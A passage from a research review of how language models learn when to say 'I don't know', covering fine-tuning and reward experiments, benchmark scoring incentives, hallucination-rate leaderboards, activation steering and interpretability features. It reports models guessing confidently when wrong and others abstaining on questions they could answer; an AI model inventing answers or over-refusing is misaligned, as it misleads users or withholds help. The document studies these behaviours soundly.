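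Random placement made such a difference because it kept the model's uncertainty from predicting where "I don't know" would occur. Suppose 400 of 1,000 training examples have "I don't know" as the answer. If they are placed at random, the model can do no better than give the phrase a 40% probability every time, which leaves an average loss of 0.67 on the choice between abstaining and answering. Knowing exactly which questions it can't answer would not lower that loss. If the 400 abstentions fall on those questions instead, the same knowledge could bring the loss close to zero.

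The model therefore learns the wording from the data, but when it uses that wording depends on something internal that varies with familiarity. If it had copied only the overall rate of abstention, it would have abstained in the same way with matched and random labels. The internal signal was not sufficient by itself, though. The version with random labels started from the same Llama 2 model and so presumably had the same signal, but its abstentions did not follow it.

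This may also explain why the Classical Chinese model could detect invented history but did not hedge more often on unfamiliar questions. Apart from the effects of topic, the admissions of ignorance in its training text are almost unrelated to which facts the model has learned.

The experiment does not show what triggers the model's abstentions. Questions that Llama 2 gets wrong tend to be about obscure subjects, so the version with matched labels may have learned to abstain on those subjects. Placing the labels at random removes their link to both obscurity and the model's own knowledge, so it cannot separate the two. Researchers could add a fourth version, with "I don't know" on the questions that a different model fails. If the version matched to Llama 2's own failures abstains more accurately than this one, obscurity cannot be the whole explanation.

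### What rewards teach

Kang and colleagues repeated the test with reinforcement learning. A right answer earned +2 and a wrong one −3. Abstaining earned −3 under one scheme and 0 under the other. If the model's chance of being right is $c$, answering earns on average

$$2c - 3(1-c) = 5c - 3$$

When abstaining scores 0, answering has a higher expected score only if $c$ is above 0.6. When abstaining scores −3, answering is never worse on average, because its expected score, $5c - 3$, is never below −3. A blind guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right and scores −1.75 on average, which is worse than abstaining in the first case but better in the second.

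As expected from the arithmetic, the models guessed more often on less familiar questions under the first scheme and abstained more often on them under the second. The results don't show whether the models switched near 60%, but other researchers have since estimated such thresholds in chat models.

Before the reinforcement learning on TriviaQA, Kang and colleagues trained the model to say "I don't know" 40% of the time. This step probably mattered because reinforcement learning strengthens replies that a model already produces, and a model that never abstains has no abstentions to reward.

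Adding 3 to each reward in the first scheme and dividing by 5 gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Most language model benchmarks are scored this way. Vempala and co-authors at OpenAI criticise this rule because it never favours abstaining. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used it. The tenth, WildBench, rates replies on a scale, but "I don't know" may still score lower under its criteria than a reasonable answer that contains made-up claims.

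If two models have the same knowledge, but one admits when it is unsure and the other always guesses, the guesser will rank higher on these benchmarks. Developers who want a high ranking therefore have a reason to prefer it. This is an argument about incentives, and developers can train models with different rewards from those in the benchmarks. Kang and colleagues' first scheme gives the argument some experimental support, since it has the same incentives as an ordinary exam and produced guessing.

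The paper Vempala co-authored also explains why fine-tuning has so much guessing to suppress. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, a calibrated base model's error rate should be at least about as high as the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should invent at least 20% of the birthdays it gives. The number of facts that appear once helps estimate how many the text leaves out, just as naturalists estimate the number of unseen species from those seen once. The result holds even if the text contains no errors and includes some "I don't know" replies.

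Errors are not inevitable after base training, however. A program that looks up answers in a fixed database and says "I don't know" to everything else would make none. The paper proposes changing how benchmarks score answers and stating the scoring rule in the question. For a confidence threshold $t$, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its formula gives 3. Kang and colleagues' second scheme fits the formula with $t = 0.6$, because its penalty is 1.5 times its reward.

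### Abstaining in a new format

A model could learn to abstain in one format without being able to use the same information in another. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, using a training method called ESMA (Evolution Strategy for Metacognitive Alignment). ESMA makes many copies of a model, each with small random changes to its parameters. Each copy answers a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, a question about whether it knows the answer.

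A copy earns 2 points for a right answer it said it knew, none for a wrong answer it said it knew, and 1 point for any answer it said it didn't know, whether right or wrong. ESMA then moves the original model towards the changes that scored best and repeats the process. The points for right answers prevent a copy from scoring perfectly by answering everything wrong and saying it didn't know.

Park and colleagues tested the model with a single prompt that ESMA had never used. It contained the trivia question and told the model to return "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. They counted a reply as aligned if the model answered correctly, or abstained when it did not know the answer. For Qwen2.5 3B, aligned replies rose from 59.88% to 78.07%.

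Subtracting the right answers from the aligned replies gives a rough figure for how much of the alignment came from abstaining.

| Model | Aligned replies | Right answers | Aligned abstentions (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 52.3% → 64.6% | 38.2% → 35.5% | 14% → 29% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 59.9% → 78.1% | 35.4% → 40.9% | 25% → 37% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.1% → 66.8% | 49.5% → 56.9% | 11% → 10% |

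In the largest model, the whole improvement came from more right answers. The two smaller models did abstain more, though some of this was general caution. Before ESMA, the 3B model got almost the same share of questions right whether or not the prompt offered abstention. After ESMA, it got 51.2% right without the offer and 40.9% with it, so it seems to have abstained on a fair number of questions it could have answered correctly.

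The yes-or-no question from training separates caution from self-knowledge more cleanly. Park and colleagues used a measure from psychology:

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{hit rate}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{false alarm rate})$$

The hit rate is how often the model says it knows the answer to questions it gets right, and the false alarm rate is how often it says so for questions it gets wrong. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts each rate into a position on a bell curve. A model that says it knows equally often in both cases has a $d'$ of 0, no matter how often that is.

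For the 3B model, $d'$ rose from 0.29 to 1.02. The published rates imply that before fine-tuning it said "yes" to about 23% of the questions it got right and 15% of those it got wrong, and afterwards to about 71% and 31%. OpenAI's GPT 5.2, a much larger model from 2025, scored 0.94. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.68 because it claimed to know the answer to 96% of the questions, including most of those it got wrong.

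### Invented facts

The 3B model's success with a new prompt shows that it had learned more than a format, but it could still have learned to recognize rare topics rather than its own uncertainty. A model that recognizes rare topics would say "no" when asked whether it knows the answer to a question about one, and "I don't know" when asked the question itself.

To reduce this problem, Park and colleagues used FictionalQA, a set of questions about invented events. They trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on half of the questions and answers, after which it got 52% right. They then applied ESMA using ordinary trivia, without asking the model during this training whether it knew the invented facts. Its $d'$ on those facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65. Fame cannot explain the increase, because the events are invented. This experiment is therefore better evidence for an internal signal than the one with the new prompt.

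But a model trained on a question has seen its wording as well as its answer, so it may recognise the question without detecting whether it can produce the answer. Such recognition would still fit the internal-state account. A model that relied on it would misjudge questions it had seen but whose answers it had failed to learn, so testing those questions separately would show how much the model relies on recognition.

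After ESMA, the share of questions on which the model's "yes" or "no" matched its performance fell from 53.92% to 48.97%. The model got 48.91% of the questions wrong, so it would have scored almost the same by saying "no" every time. If it did say "no" to nearly everything, the $d'$ of 0.65 depends on a few "yes" replies and could easily change if the experiment were repeated.

Measuring the probability the model assigns to "yes", instead of counting its replies, would avoid this difficulty. Park and colleagues did this for ordinary trivia. They found that after ESMA, a right answer had about a 75% chance of receiving a higher probability of "yes" than a wrong one, up from 60% for the 3B model. Repeating this analysis on the invented facts would be a much stronger test.

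### Hedges taken from the model's own answers

Fine-tuning can also teach models to express degrees of doubt. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) credit Lin and colleagues (2022) with first training GPT-3 to state how likely its answer was to be correct, using phrases such as "high confidence". Eikema and colleagues' method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, instead trains a model to match its hedges to how much its answers vary across repeated samples, and needs no information about which answers are right.

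The model answers each question ten times, and its confidence in an answer is the share of the other nine that don't contradict it, much as in Liu and Cohan's study. A confidence of 0.67, for example, corresponds to "likely" on a scale that Eikema and colleagues took from research on how people interpret such hedges. A second model adds the hedge to the answer, and the original model trains on the rewritten answers so that it learns to express its confidence without generating ten answers first.

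Eikema and colleagues scored how well the strength of each hedge matched the model's confidence, averaging over low, middle and high levels of confidence. A score of 1 means a perfect match and 0.5 means no relationship. OLMo2 13B scored 0.52 before tuning and 0.58 when prompted to express uncertainty. Tuning on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure subjects, raised the score to 0.78. The tuned model scored 0.76 and 0.77 on two other sets of questions it had not trained on. The share of right answers fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points.

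Eikema and colleagues also replaced the whole set of hedges in some versions of the training, for example using "reasonably possible" instead of "likely". The score stayed about the same, at 0.80. As in the exam with B and C, the model learned the words from the training data but used its own information about when to apply them.

Recognizing rare topics would explain part of this, because a model's answers to obscure questions usually vary more. However, it cannot explain why the hedge changes between answers to the same question. Asked who directed the film *Anything Else*, the tuned model attached "very likely" or "quite likely" to the answer Woody Allen, but "almost impossible" to the answer Hartman Genus. The topic was the same, so the model must have used something about the answer. Researchers could measure how common this is by calculating the score within each question, comparing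 only hedges on different answers.

The tuned model's replies can also mislead. More than half of its PopQA answers contained "impossible" or "almost impossible", as in the statement that it was almost impossible that Roger Michell directed *Two of Us*. People would take this to mean that someone else directed the film, but the model had no consistent answer, so "I don't know" would be more accurate. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times also learns to label it as certain.

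### How often leading models guess

Commercial chat models differ greatly in how readily they abstain. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. When the test launched, the paper reported that all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one. A revised version of the test, from October 2026, drops questions that had become too easy.

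The firm's "hallucination rate" measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one:

$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partial answers} + \text{questions not attempted}}$$

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed GPT-6.2 Astra second for accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis' results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67 for Claude Fable 5.2. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so readers can estimate the missing figures.

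| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | about 57% |

The model that answered the most questions correctly was also the most likely to answer wrongly when it lacked the right answer. It still gave fewer wrong answers in total than Opus 5.5, because it lacked the right answer less often. Guessing improves the expected net score when confidence is above 50%, since a wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds.

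A low rate does not show that a model can tell which questions it can't answer, since a program that refused every question would score 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%, lower than almost every leading model's. The rate also counts mistakes that are hardly guesses, because the model would repeat them with full confidence. Judging self-knowledge would also require measuring how often each model abstains on questions that it answers correctly when it has to answer.

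The rate can change quickly between models from the same company. On the earlier version of the test, it fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly (Artificial Analysis, 2026). New knowledge therefore can't account for most of the drop. Different rewards for abstaining could produce it without improving the model's ability to detect gaps in its knowledge, as they did in Kang and colleagues' experiment with Llama 2.

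## An experiment on whether confidence causes abstention

A model may abstain more often because it is less sure of its answers, or because it requires more certainty before it gives one. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tried to change each of these separately. They describe abstention as a process with two stages. The model first forms an answer and some confidence $C$ in it, then compares that confidence with a threshold $T$:

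$$P(\text{abstain}) = \sigma\left(\frac{T-C}{\tau}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. When confidence equals the threshold, the model has an even chance of abstaining, and $\tau$ sets how gradually that chance changes on either side. The reported values for GPT-4o are a threshold of 0.77 and a $\tau$ of 0.2. With these values, a model abstains 73% of the time at a confidence of 0.57 and 27% of the time at 0.97.

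The experiment had four phases. The first measured the model's confidence, and the second tested whether that confidence predicted abstention. The researchers altered the model's internal activations to change its confidence in the third phase, and told the model which threshold to use in the fourth.

### Confidence before abstention is possible

In Phase 1, GPT-4o answered 1,000 questions from SimpleQA as a multiple-choice test. Each question had the right answer and three wrong ones: one similar to the right answer, one less similar and one unrelated. For example, a question about the winner of an engineering award had "Golden Gate" as its unrelated option. The model had to choose one of the four options and got 63.7% of the questions right.

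Kumaran and colleagues measured the model's confidence as the probability it gave to the number of its chosen option. These probabilities were far too high, so they divided the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. They fitted the constant on another 1,000 questions, and for GPT-4o it was 4.1. If the scores for four options are 8, 4, 0 and 0, dividing them by 4.1 lowers the first option's probability from 98% to 60%.

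The model could not abstain in this phase, so the confidence measure cannot reflect a decision to abstain. It predicts accuracy only modestly. The main text gives an AUROC of 0.90 for GPT-4o (chance is 0.5), but the supplement gives 0.75 for the same 1,000 questions. A later study of 2,000 such questions found 0.74, so the lower figure is probably correct.

### Adding an option to abstain

Phase 2 repeated the questions with a fifth choice, which let the model abstain. The prompt instructed the model to choose "5" if no answer seemed clearly correct. It also said that some questions might not have a clearly correct answer, although all of them did, and that "it's better to be safe than sorry". GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Kumaran and colleagues ran the same test on three other chat models.

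| Model | Abstained | Even chance of abstaining at | Right in Phase 1 | Right when it chose to answer | Right in Phase 1 on questions it later skipped (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 77% confidence | 63.7% | 69% | 60% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.2% | 38% | 55.1% | 57% | 50% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82.0% | 74% | 67.7% | 77% | 66% |
| Qwen 80B | 43.8% | 68% | 65.8% | 71% | 59% |

The last column is estimated from the other results, assuming the models were as accurate on the questions they answered as they had been on the same questions in Phase 1. By this estimate, GPT-4o had picked the right option in Phase 1 for about 60% of the questions it later skipped. All four models were more accurate on the questions they answered than on those they skipped, but only by 7 to 13 percentage points, so these abstentions were weak evidence that a model's best guess was wrong.

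To test what drove the abstentions, Kumaran and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the chance of abstaining from a weighted sum of predictors. In its simplest form it is the two-stage formula with the terms rearranged:

$$P(\text{abstain}) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_C C)$$

The threshold is then $-\beta_0/\beta_C$, and $\tau$ is $1/|\beta_C|$. They compared confidence with three rival predictors:

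- difficulty, or how often GPT-4o got the question right in 20 runs with the options in different orders
- retrievability, or how closely the question resembled the openings of the Wikipedia articles that a search returned
- wording, represented by ten numbers derived from a small text encoder's output for the question.

When used as the only predictor, confidence had a pseudo-R² of 0.106, compared with 0.019 for difficulty, 0.017 for wording and 0.005 for retrievability. Pseudo-R² is 0 for a prediction that uses only the overall rate of abstention and 1 for a perfect prediction. Confidence therefore predicted abstention much better than the other variables did, but left most of the behaviour unexplained. A regression using only the overall rate would give GPT-4o's actual choices a typical probability of 50%, and adding confidence raises that to 54%.

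In a regression that included every predictor, scaled to have the same spread, confidence had an effect of 0.99, compared with 0.10 for retrievability, 0.11 for difficulty and 0.11 for the strongest wording component. Kumaran and colleagues therefore conclude that confidence mattered roughly ten times as much as any other predictor.

The figure for wording looks like a mistake, because the supplement lists the same value, 0.106, for this component before the adjustment. The adjustment does not change the ratio of an effect to its standard error, which was 10.6 for confidence and 4.0 for this component. Confidence therefore probably mattered three or four times as much as the strongest aspect of wording.

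The reported threshold of 77% has a similar problem. Kumaran and colleagues attribute it to the regression with confidence alone, but the coefficients they print for that regression, 2.746 and −4.871, give 56%. The coefficients of the full regression do give 77% for a question of average difficulty and retrievability. Both regressions describe the same 1,000 choices, so their thresholds should be close. The thresholds reported for the other three models are consistent with their printed coefficients.

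### Whether the rivals had a fair chance

Of the three rivals, wording comes closest to the convention account, but the experiment describes it very coarsely, with ten numbers that capture 23% of the variation in the encoder's output. Seo and colleagues' classifier predicted a model's right answers fairly well from the output of a similarly small encoder, so using more of the encoder's output here might have explained more of the abstentions.

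The convention account also covers genre and setting, which this test could not address because all 1,000 questions used the same prompt. At most, the regression shows that topic and phrasing do not determine which questions GPT-4o skips.

The rare-topic confound is also hard to rule out with these measures. If retrievability indicated how obscure a subject was, it should correlate with difficulty, but the correlation was only 0.03. The search found nothing usable for about a third of the questions, and these all received a retrievability score of zero. Counting how often each person or place appears in web text would measure obscurity more directly.

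Question difficulty was the most demanding control, because for GPT-4o it directly estimates what the model can answer. Difficulty predicted abstention poorly, while confidence predicted it much better. This favours the explanation that abstention depends on an internal signal over the explanation that the model reacts to hard questions in general. But it also means that GPT-4o's abstentions were only weakly related to how reliably it could answer the questions.

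The comparison may have unfairly favoured confidence over the difficulty score, because confidence comes from a single order of the options while the difficulty score averages over many. Models tend to favour certain positions in a list, so an answer's position can raise the model's measured confidence in it. If Phase 2 kept the same order, this preference would have affected both the confidence and the later choice.

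A fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, abstained on only 4% of the questions, and Kumaran and colleagues left it out of the analysis. Their statement that confidence predicted abstention in every model therefore covers only models that abstained fairly often. Llama's 40 or so abstentions would still have allowed a rough check of whether it abstained on the questions where its confidence was lowest.

### Steering confidence

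A correlation between confidence and abstention would also arise if something else caused both. In Phase 3, Kumaran and colleagues used activation steering on Gemma 3 27B, whose internal activations are open to inspection. They first ranked questions by the margin between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining:

$$m = \max(C_1, C_2, C_3, C_4) - C_5$$

They chose 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly, 25 with a high margin and 25 with a low one. They subtracted the low-margin group's average activations from the high-margin group's to get a "high-confidence" vector, and reversed it to get a "low-confidence" one. They then added one of these vectors to the model's activations at the end of the prompt on 500 other questions.

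Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of these questions. Averaged across the layers where steering worked best, it abstained on 66.5% with the strongest low-confidence steering and 7.0% with the strongest high-confidence steering. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% under low-confidence steering to 53.7% under high-confidence steering, as one would expect if it was attempting more of the questions it was unsure about.

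The intervention clearly changed abstention, but the vector may have done so without changing how sure Gemma was of its answers. The two groups of questions differed not only in the probability of the best answer but also in the probability of choosing "5", which averaged 0.12 in the high-margin group and 0.27 in the low-margin group. The vector may therefore include a direct push towards or away from abstaining.

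Kumaran and colleagues studied how the steering worked with a mediation analysis, which divides an effect among the intermediate changes that might produce it. They attributed 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence from abstaining to the real options, and 26% to a change in the decision rule, which is how likely Gemma was to abstain at a given level of confidence.

The 67% is weak evidence about the cause, because the shift in confidence is almost the same thing as the outcome. It is the change in the margin $m$:

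$$\text{shift} = m_{\text{steered}} - m_{\text{unsteered}}$$

Gemma always gave its most probable reply, so it abstained whenever the margin was negative. Without steering, the best answer had an average probability of 0.37 and "5" had an average of 0.25, which gives a margin of 0.12. If steering lowered that margin by 0.20, to −0.08, Gemma would abstain by choosing "5". A vector that only made the digit "5" more probable would also lower the margin, and in the analysis, much of its effect would appear to come from confidence.

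For the same reason, it is not very informative that confidence in the real options rose when confidence in abstaining fell. The five probabilities add up to 1, so when one falls, at least one other has to rise.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), a follow-up by the same lead author, avoids part of this problem. Gemma 4 31B first answered a question with no option to abstain. In a separate exchange, it was given its answer and chose "A" to show it to a user or "B" to withhold it. Kumaran built the steering vectors from activations just after the first answer, before any mention of withholding it, so the vectors could not contain a preference for "B".

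One vector separated answers with high and low token probability, and another separated answers that the model rated as more or less likely to be right. The two vectors overlapped, and Kumaran removed the part they shared from each. Both remainders still changed how often the model withheld answers on 200 test questions. Steering toward low confidence with the self-rating vector made the model withhold answers more often. Steering toward high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model rarely withheld answers to begin with.

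This is better evidence that a state formed before any mention of abstention can influence whether the model abstains. But the rare-topic confound remains, because a model's most and least confident answers are probably about subjects that differ in fame. A vector built from those answers could represent how familiar the subject is instead of how confident the model is in its answer. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing high- and low-confidence answers to the same question with its options in different orders, which would keep the subject fixed.

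### Setting the threshold by instruction

Phase 4 intervened on the second stage. The prompt told each model to estimate, without writing it down, the probability that its answer was right. The model was told to give its answer if that probability was above a stated threshold, and otherwise to choose "5", which now meant asking an all-knowing adviser. The threshold ranged from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten.

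Abstention rose with the stated threshold and fell with the confidence from Phase 1. In GPT-4o the two had almost equal effects, 1.03 for the threshold and 1.09 for confidence. Kumaran and colleagues then calculated the stated threshold at which each model had an even chance of abstaining:

$$T_{50} = \text{shift} + \text{scale} \times C$$

A model that followed the instruction exactly would have a shift of 0 and a scale of 1, so the even point for an answer it held with 80% confidence would be a stated threshold of 80%.

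| Model | Shift | Scale | Even point at 80% confidence | Pseudo-R² with threshold only | With confidence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −97.6 | 1.80 | 46% | 0.105 | 0.241 |
| Qwen 80B | −52.3 | 1.49 | 67% | 0.111 | 0.207 |
| DeepSeek 671B | −8.5 | 1.05 | 76% | 0.092 | 0.128 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.0 | 0.66 | 54% | 0.342 | 0.368 |

All four models abstained too often at this level of confidence, GPT-4o most of all. Its fitted curve implies that when it was 60% confident in an answer, it abstained about 40% of the time even at a stated threshold of 0%, where it should have answered every question. DeepSeek came closest to following the rule on average, but its choices were the least predictable.

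Some of these departures may come from how confidence was measured. Each model was instructed to rate its confidence in its own answer, but the analysis used token probabilities from Phase 1, and the two measures were only moderately related.

With the original prompt, the threshold had little effect on Gemma, which abstained on less than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80% and on about a third above that. Kumaran and colleagues had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt and chose the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. That choice partly explains the strong effect of the threshold in Gemma. It is less likely to explain the additional effect of confidence, but that effect was small.

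### The confidence a model reports

Kumaran and colleagues also measured verbal confidence. After Phase 1, they showed each model its own answer and asked it to choose one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings predicted accuracy poorly, with an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for token probabilities.

Verbal confidence still predicted abstention in all four models after the regression controlled for token probability, difficulty, retrievability and wording. For GPT-4o in Phase 2, adding verbal confidence raised the pseudo-R² from 0.153 to 0.215. In Gemma and Qwen, verbal confidence predicted abstention slightly better than token probability did. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that whether a model abstains depends on both the probabilities that produced its answer and a separate evaluation of that answer.

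Gemma's activations just before it answered in Phase 1 also helped predict whether it would abstain in Phase 2, even after controlling for both kinds of confidence (AUROC 0.77). Wording, difficulty and retrievability explained little of this. Kumaran and colleagues don't identify the extra information in the activations, but confidence as they measured it was only one influence on Gemma's choice.

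In the follow-up, Kumaran asked whether verbal confidence is more closely related to being right or to being willing to give the answer. The measure was a difference between two AUROCs:

$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

Across eight models, including four that reason at length before answering, verbal confidence predicted abstention better than correctness, by 0.16 on average. The average difference for token probability was not distinguishable from zero.

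A positive difference is not surprising. If a model abstains whenever its confidence falls below a threshold, its confidence will predict abstention well even if it predicts correctness badly, since correctness depends on facts the model may never have learned. Kumaran recognises this and adds a second test for the four models that do not reason before answering. The part of verbal confidence that token probability could not explain still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, no better than chance.

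Verbal confidence therefore seems to reflect both some information about the answer and the model's willingness to stand by it, which has little to do with accuracy. Kumaran suggests that post-training may have rewarded signals that control the model's caution without tying those signals closely to the truth.

This complicates the case for the internal-state account. Token probability fits the definition of internal uncertainty reasonably well, and the follow-up found that steering along the direction for token probability changed abstention. A general readiness to commit to an answer may be just as real and affect abstention just as much, but then "I don't know" would not be a sign that the model lacks knowledge.

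### How caution in the prompt changes the rate

The follow-up shows that wording can change the threshold. GPT-4o withheld 72.2% of its answers when the prompt warned it to be careful, and 34.6% when Kumaran removed the warning. The questions and answers were the same in both cases, so the model's confidence when it gave the answers cannot explain the difference. With either prompt, GPT-4o and the other three models tested this way withheld wrong answers more often than right ones.

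The two-stage model explains how both results can hold at once. Suppose a language model has confidences of 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% in its answers to four questions. If it abstains whenever its confidence is below a threshold of 80%, it skips three of them, and if the threshold is 40%, it skips only one. The abstention rate changes, but the model skips the question with the lowest confidence in both cases. The prompt can set the threshold. Training can also set it, as the reward schemes did in Kang and colleagues' experiment. The model's confidence determines which questions fall below the threshold.

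The large differences in how often models abstain are therefore compatible with a confidence signal in all of them. DeepSeek abstained three times as often as Gemma in Phase 2, but both models were less likely to abstain when their confidence was higher.

Models do not always adjust their threshold for abstaining when they should. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested several leading models with penalties for wrong answers. The models almost never abstained, even when the penalties were so extreme that frequent abstention would have scored best.

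This result is consistent with Phase 4, in which the prompt supplied the threshold. In the test by Wang and colleagues, a model had to work out from the penalty how cautious to be. The contrast suggests that models are better at applying a threshold than at choosing a sensible one, although the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. GPT-4o's response to "better to be safe than sorry" fits this explanation, because that phrase calls for caution directly and requires no calculation.

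All of these tests explicitly offered abstention as an option. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, the model replied with a single digit whose meaning the prompt had just explained, so it did not need to have learned when people write "I don't know". The experiment shows that chat models can use something like confidence to follow an instruction to abstain, but not that the same signal produces an unprompted "I don't know" in ordinary conversation, where the habits of human writers could influence the reply more.

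The main experiment also tested only post-trained models, so it cannot show when the link between confidence and abstention arose. Pretraining might create the link, or post-training might connect an existing confidence signal to a new reply, as Kang and colleagues' fine-tuning appeared to do. Running the four phases on a base model and on the chat model made from it would help distinguish these possibilities.

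## Internal features for recognising names and for hedging

Interpretability research, which studies the activity inside a model as it produces text, can help show which parts of abstention a base model already has, which parts post-training adds, and what the internal signal represents. Researchers have found a signal in several models that tracks whether the model recognises a name, which is a cruder measure than whether it can answer the question.

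### Recognised and unrecognised names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Google's Gemma 2 base models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into thousands of components, or *features*, of which only a few are active at a time. For each feature, they compared how often it was active on the last token of unknown and known names:

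$$s^{\text{unknown}} = f^{\text{unknown}} - f^{\text{known}}$$

Here $f$ is the share of names in a group on which the feature is active. A feature active on 80% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.75. To find a general signal, they scored each feature on each of the four kinds of name and kept the feature whose lowest score was highest. They found a "known" feature in the same way.

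The known feature was active on "LeBron James" and the unknown feature on "Wilson Brown", an invented player. The unknown feature was also active on slightly altered names, such as "Michael Joordan" and the film "20 Angry Men". Subject matter cannot explain the difference between real and altered names, since *12 Angry Men* is a film title too.

Both features depend on what the model has learned, so they meet the definition of internal uncertainty. But they are measured at the name, and a token's activations reflect only the text up to that point. If a question begins with "LeBron James", each feature has the same value at his name whether the rest asks for his birthday or the name of his first landlord.

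Ferrando and colleagues next steered the chat version of the smaller Gemma 2 model on 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the unknown feature raised abstention to almost 100%, and preventing the model from writing to that feature reduced abstention sharply. Adding the known feature reduced abstention slightly, and in one example made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

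The features came from autoencoders trained on the base model, but they changed a reply that Gemma's developers had encouraged in post-training. Post-training therefore seems to have connected an existing signal to a new reply.

A base model that rarely abstains could still use such a signal to retrieve facts. Attention heads copy information between tokens, and in Gemma 2 some of them retrieve facts from the last token of a name. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the feature for unknown names reduced their attention even to known names, and adding the feature for known names increased it. This use in retrieving facts may be why next-token training produces the signal without producing admissions of ignorance.

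The steering result is harder to interpret if the added feature stops the model from retrieving a fact about a famous player, because the model may then abstain because it has no answer while steered. Researchers could test this by steering the base model in the same way and checking whether it still completes sentences about famous players correctly.

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features in a chat model, Gemma 2B, that could predict an error just before the model answered. One feature distinguished questions the model would get right from those it would get wrong with an AUROC of 0.73, although the test excluded every question on which the model abstained. In ordinary text, the same feature is active in reports that the cause of a fire is still under investigation or that police have not disclosed a man's condition. A representation learned from people's writing about unknown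 facts may thus also respond to gaps in the model's own knowledge, in which case the two accounts overlap more than their definitions suggest.

### A default of declining to answer

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how recognition and abstention fit together in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The proposed circuit, or set of connected features, has three steps:

1. A question in chat format activates "can't answer" features by default.
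2. An unfamiliar name leaves these features active, and the model says it lacks the information.
3. A familiar name activates "known entity" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features and allow an answer.

The model declined to answer when asked which sport Michael Batkin plays. When the researchers activated the features for a known answer, it responded that he played chess. For Michael Jordan, those features were active without intervention, and the model answered "Basketball".

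The circuit can fail when the model recognises a name but lacks the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that other people wrote.

| Question | Name recognised | Fact available | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan's sport | Yes | Yes | Correct answer |
| Michael Batkin's sport | No | No | Abstention |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Yes, but less strongly than Jordan | Apparently not | Confident error |

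When the researchers strongly suppressed the known-entity features in the Karpathy example, the model eventually declined to answer. The circuit should also produce the opposite error, in which a model has learned one fact about an obscure person but abstains when it could have answered, because it does not recognise the name.

Recognising a name therefore seems to be a separate process from retrieving a fact about it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) argues that a self-report shows introspection only if, among other conditions, it is accurate and depends causally on the state it describes. Claude's "I don't know" depends causally on whether it recognises the name, but it describes whether Claude has the answer. It is often accurate because recognising a name and having the answer usually go together.

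The evidence for the full circuit comes from a few questions. Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. Some interventions also failed. For example, activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan.

### The chat format and policy refusals

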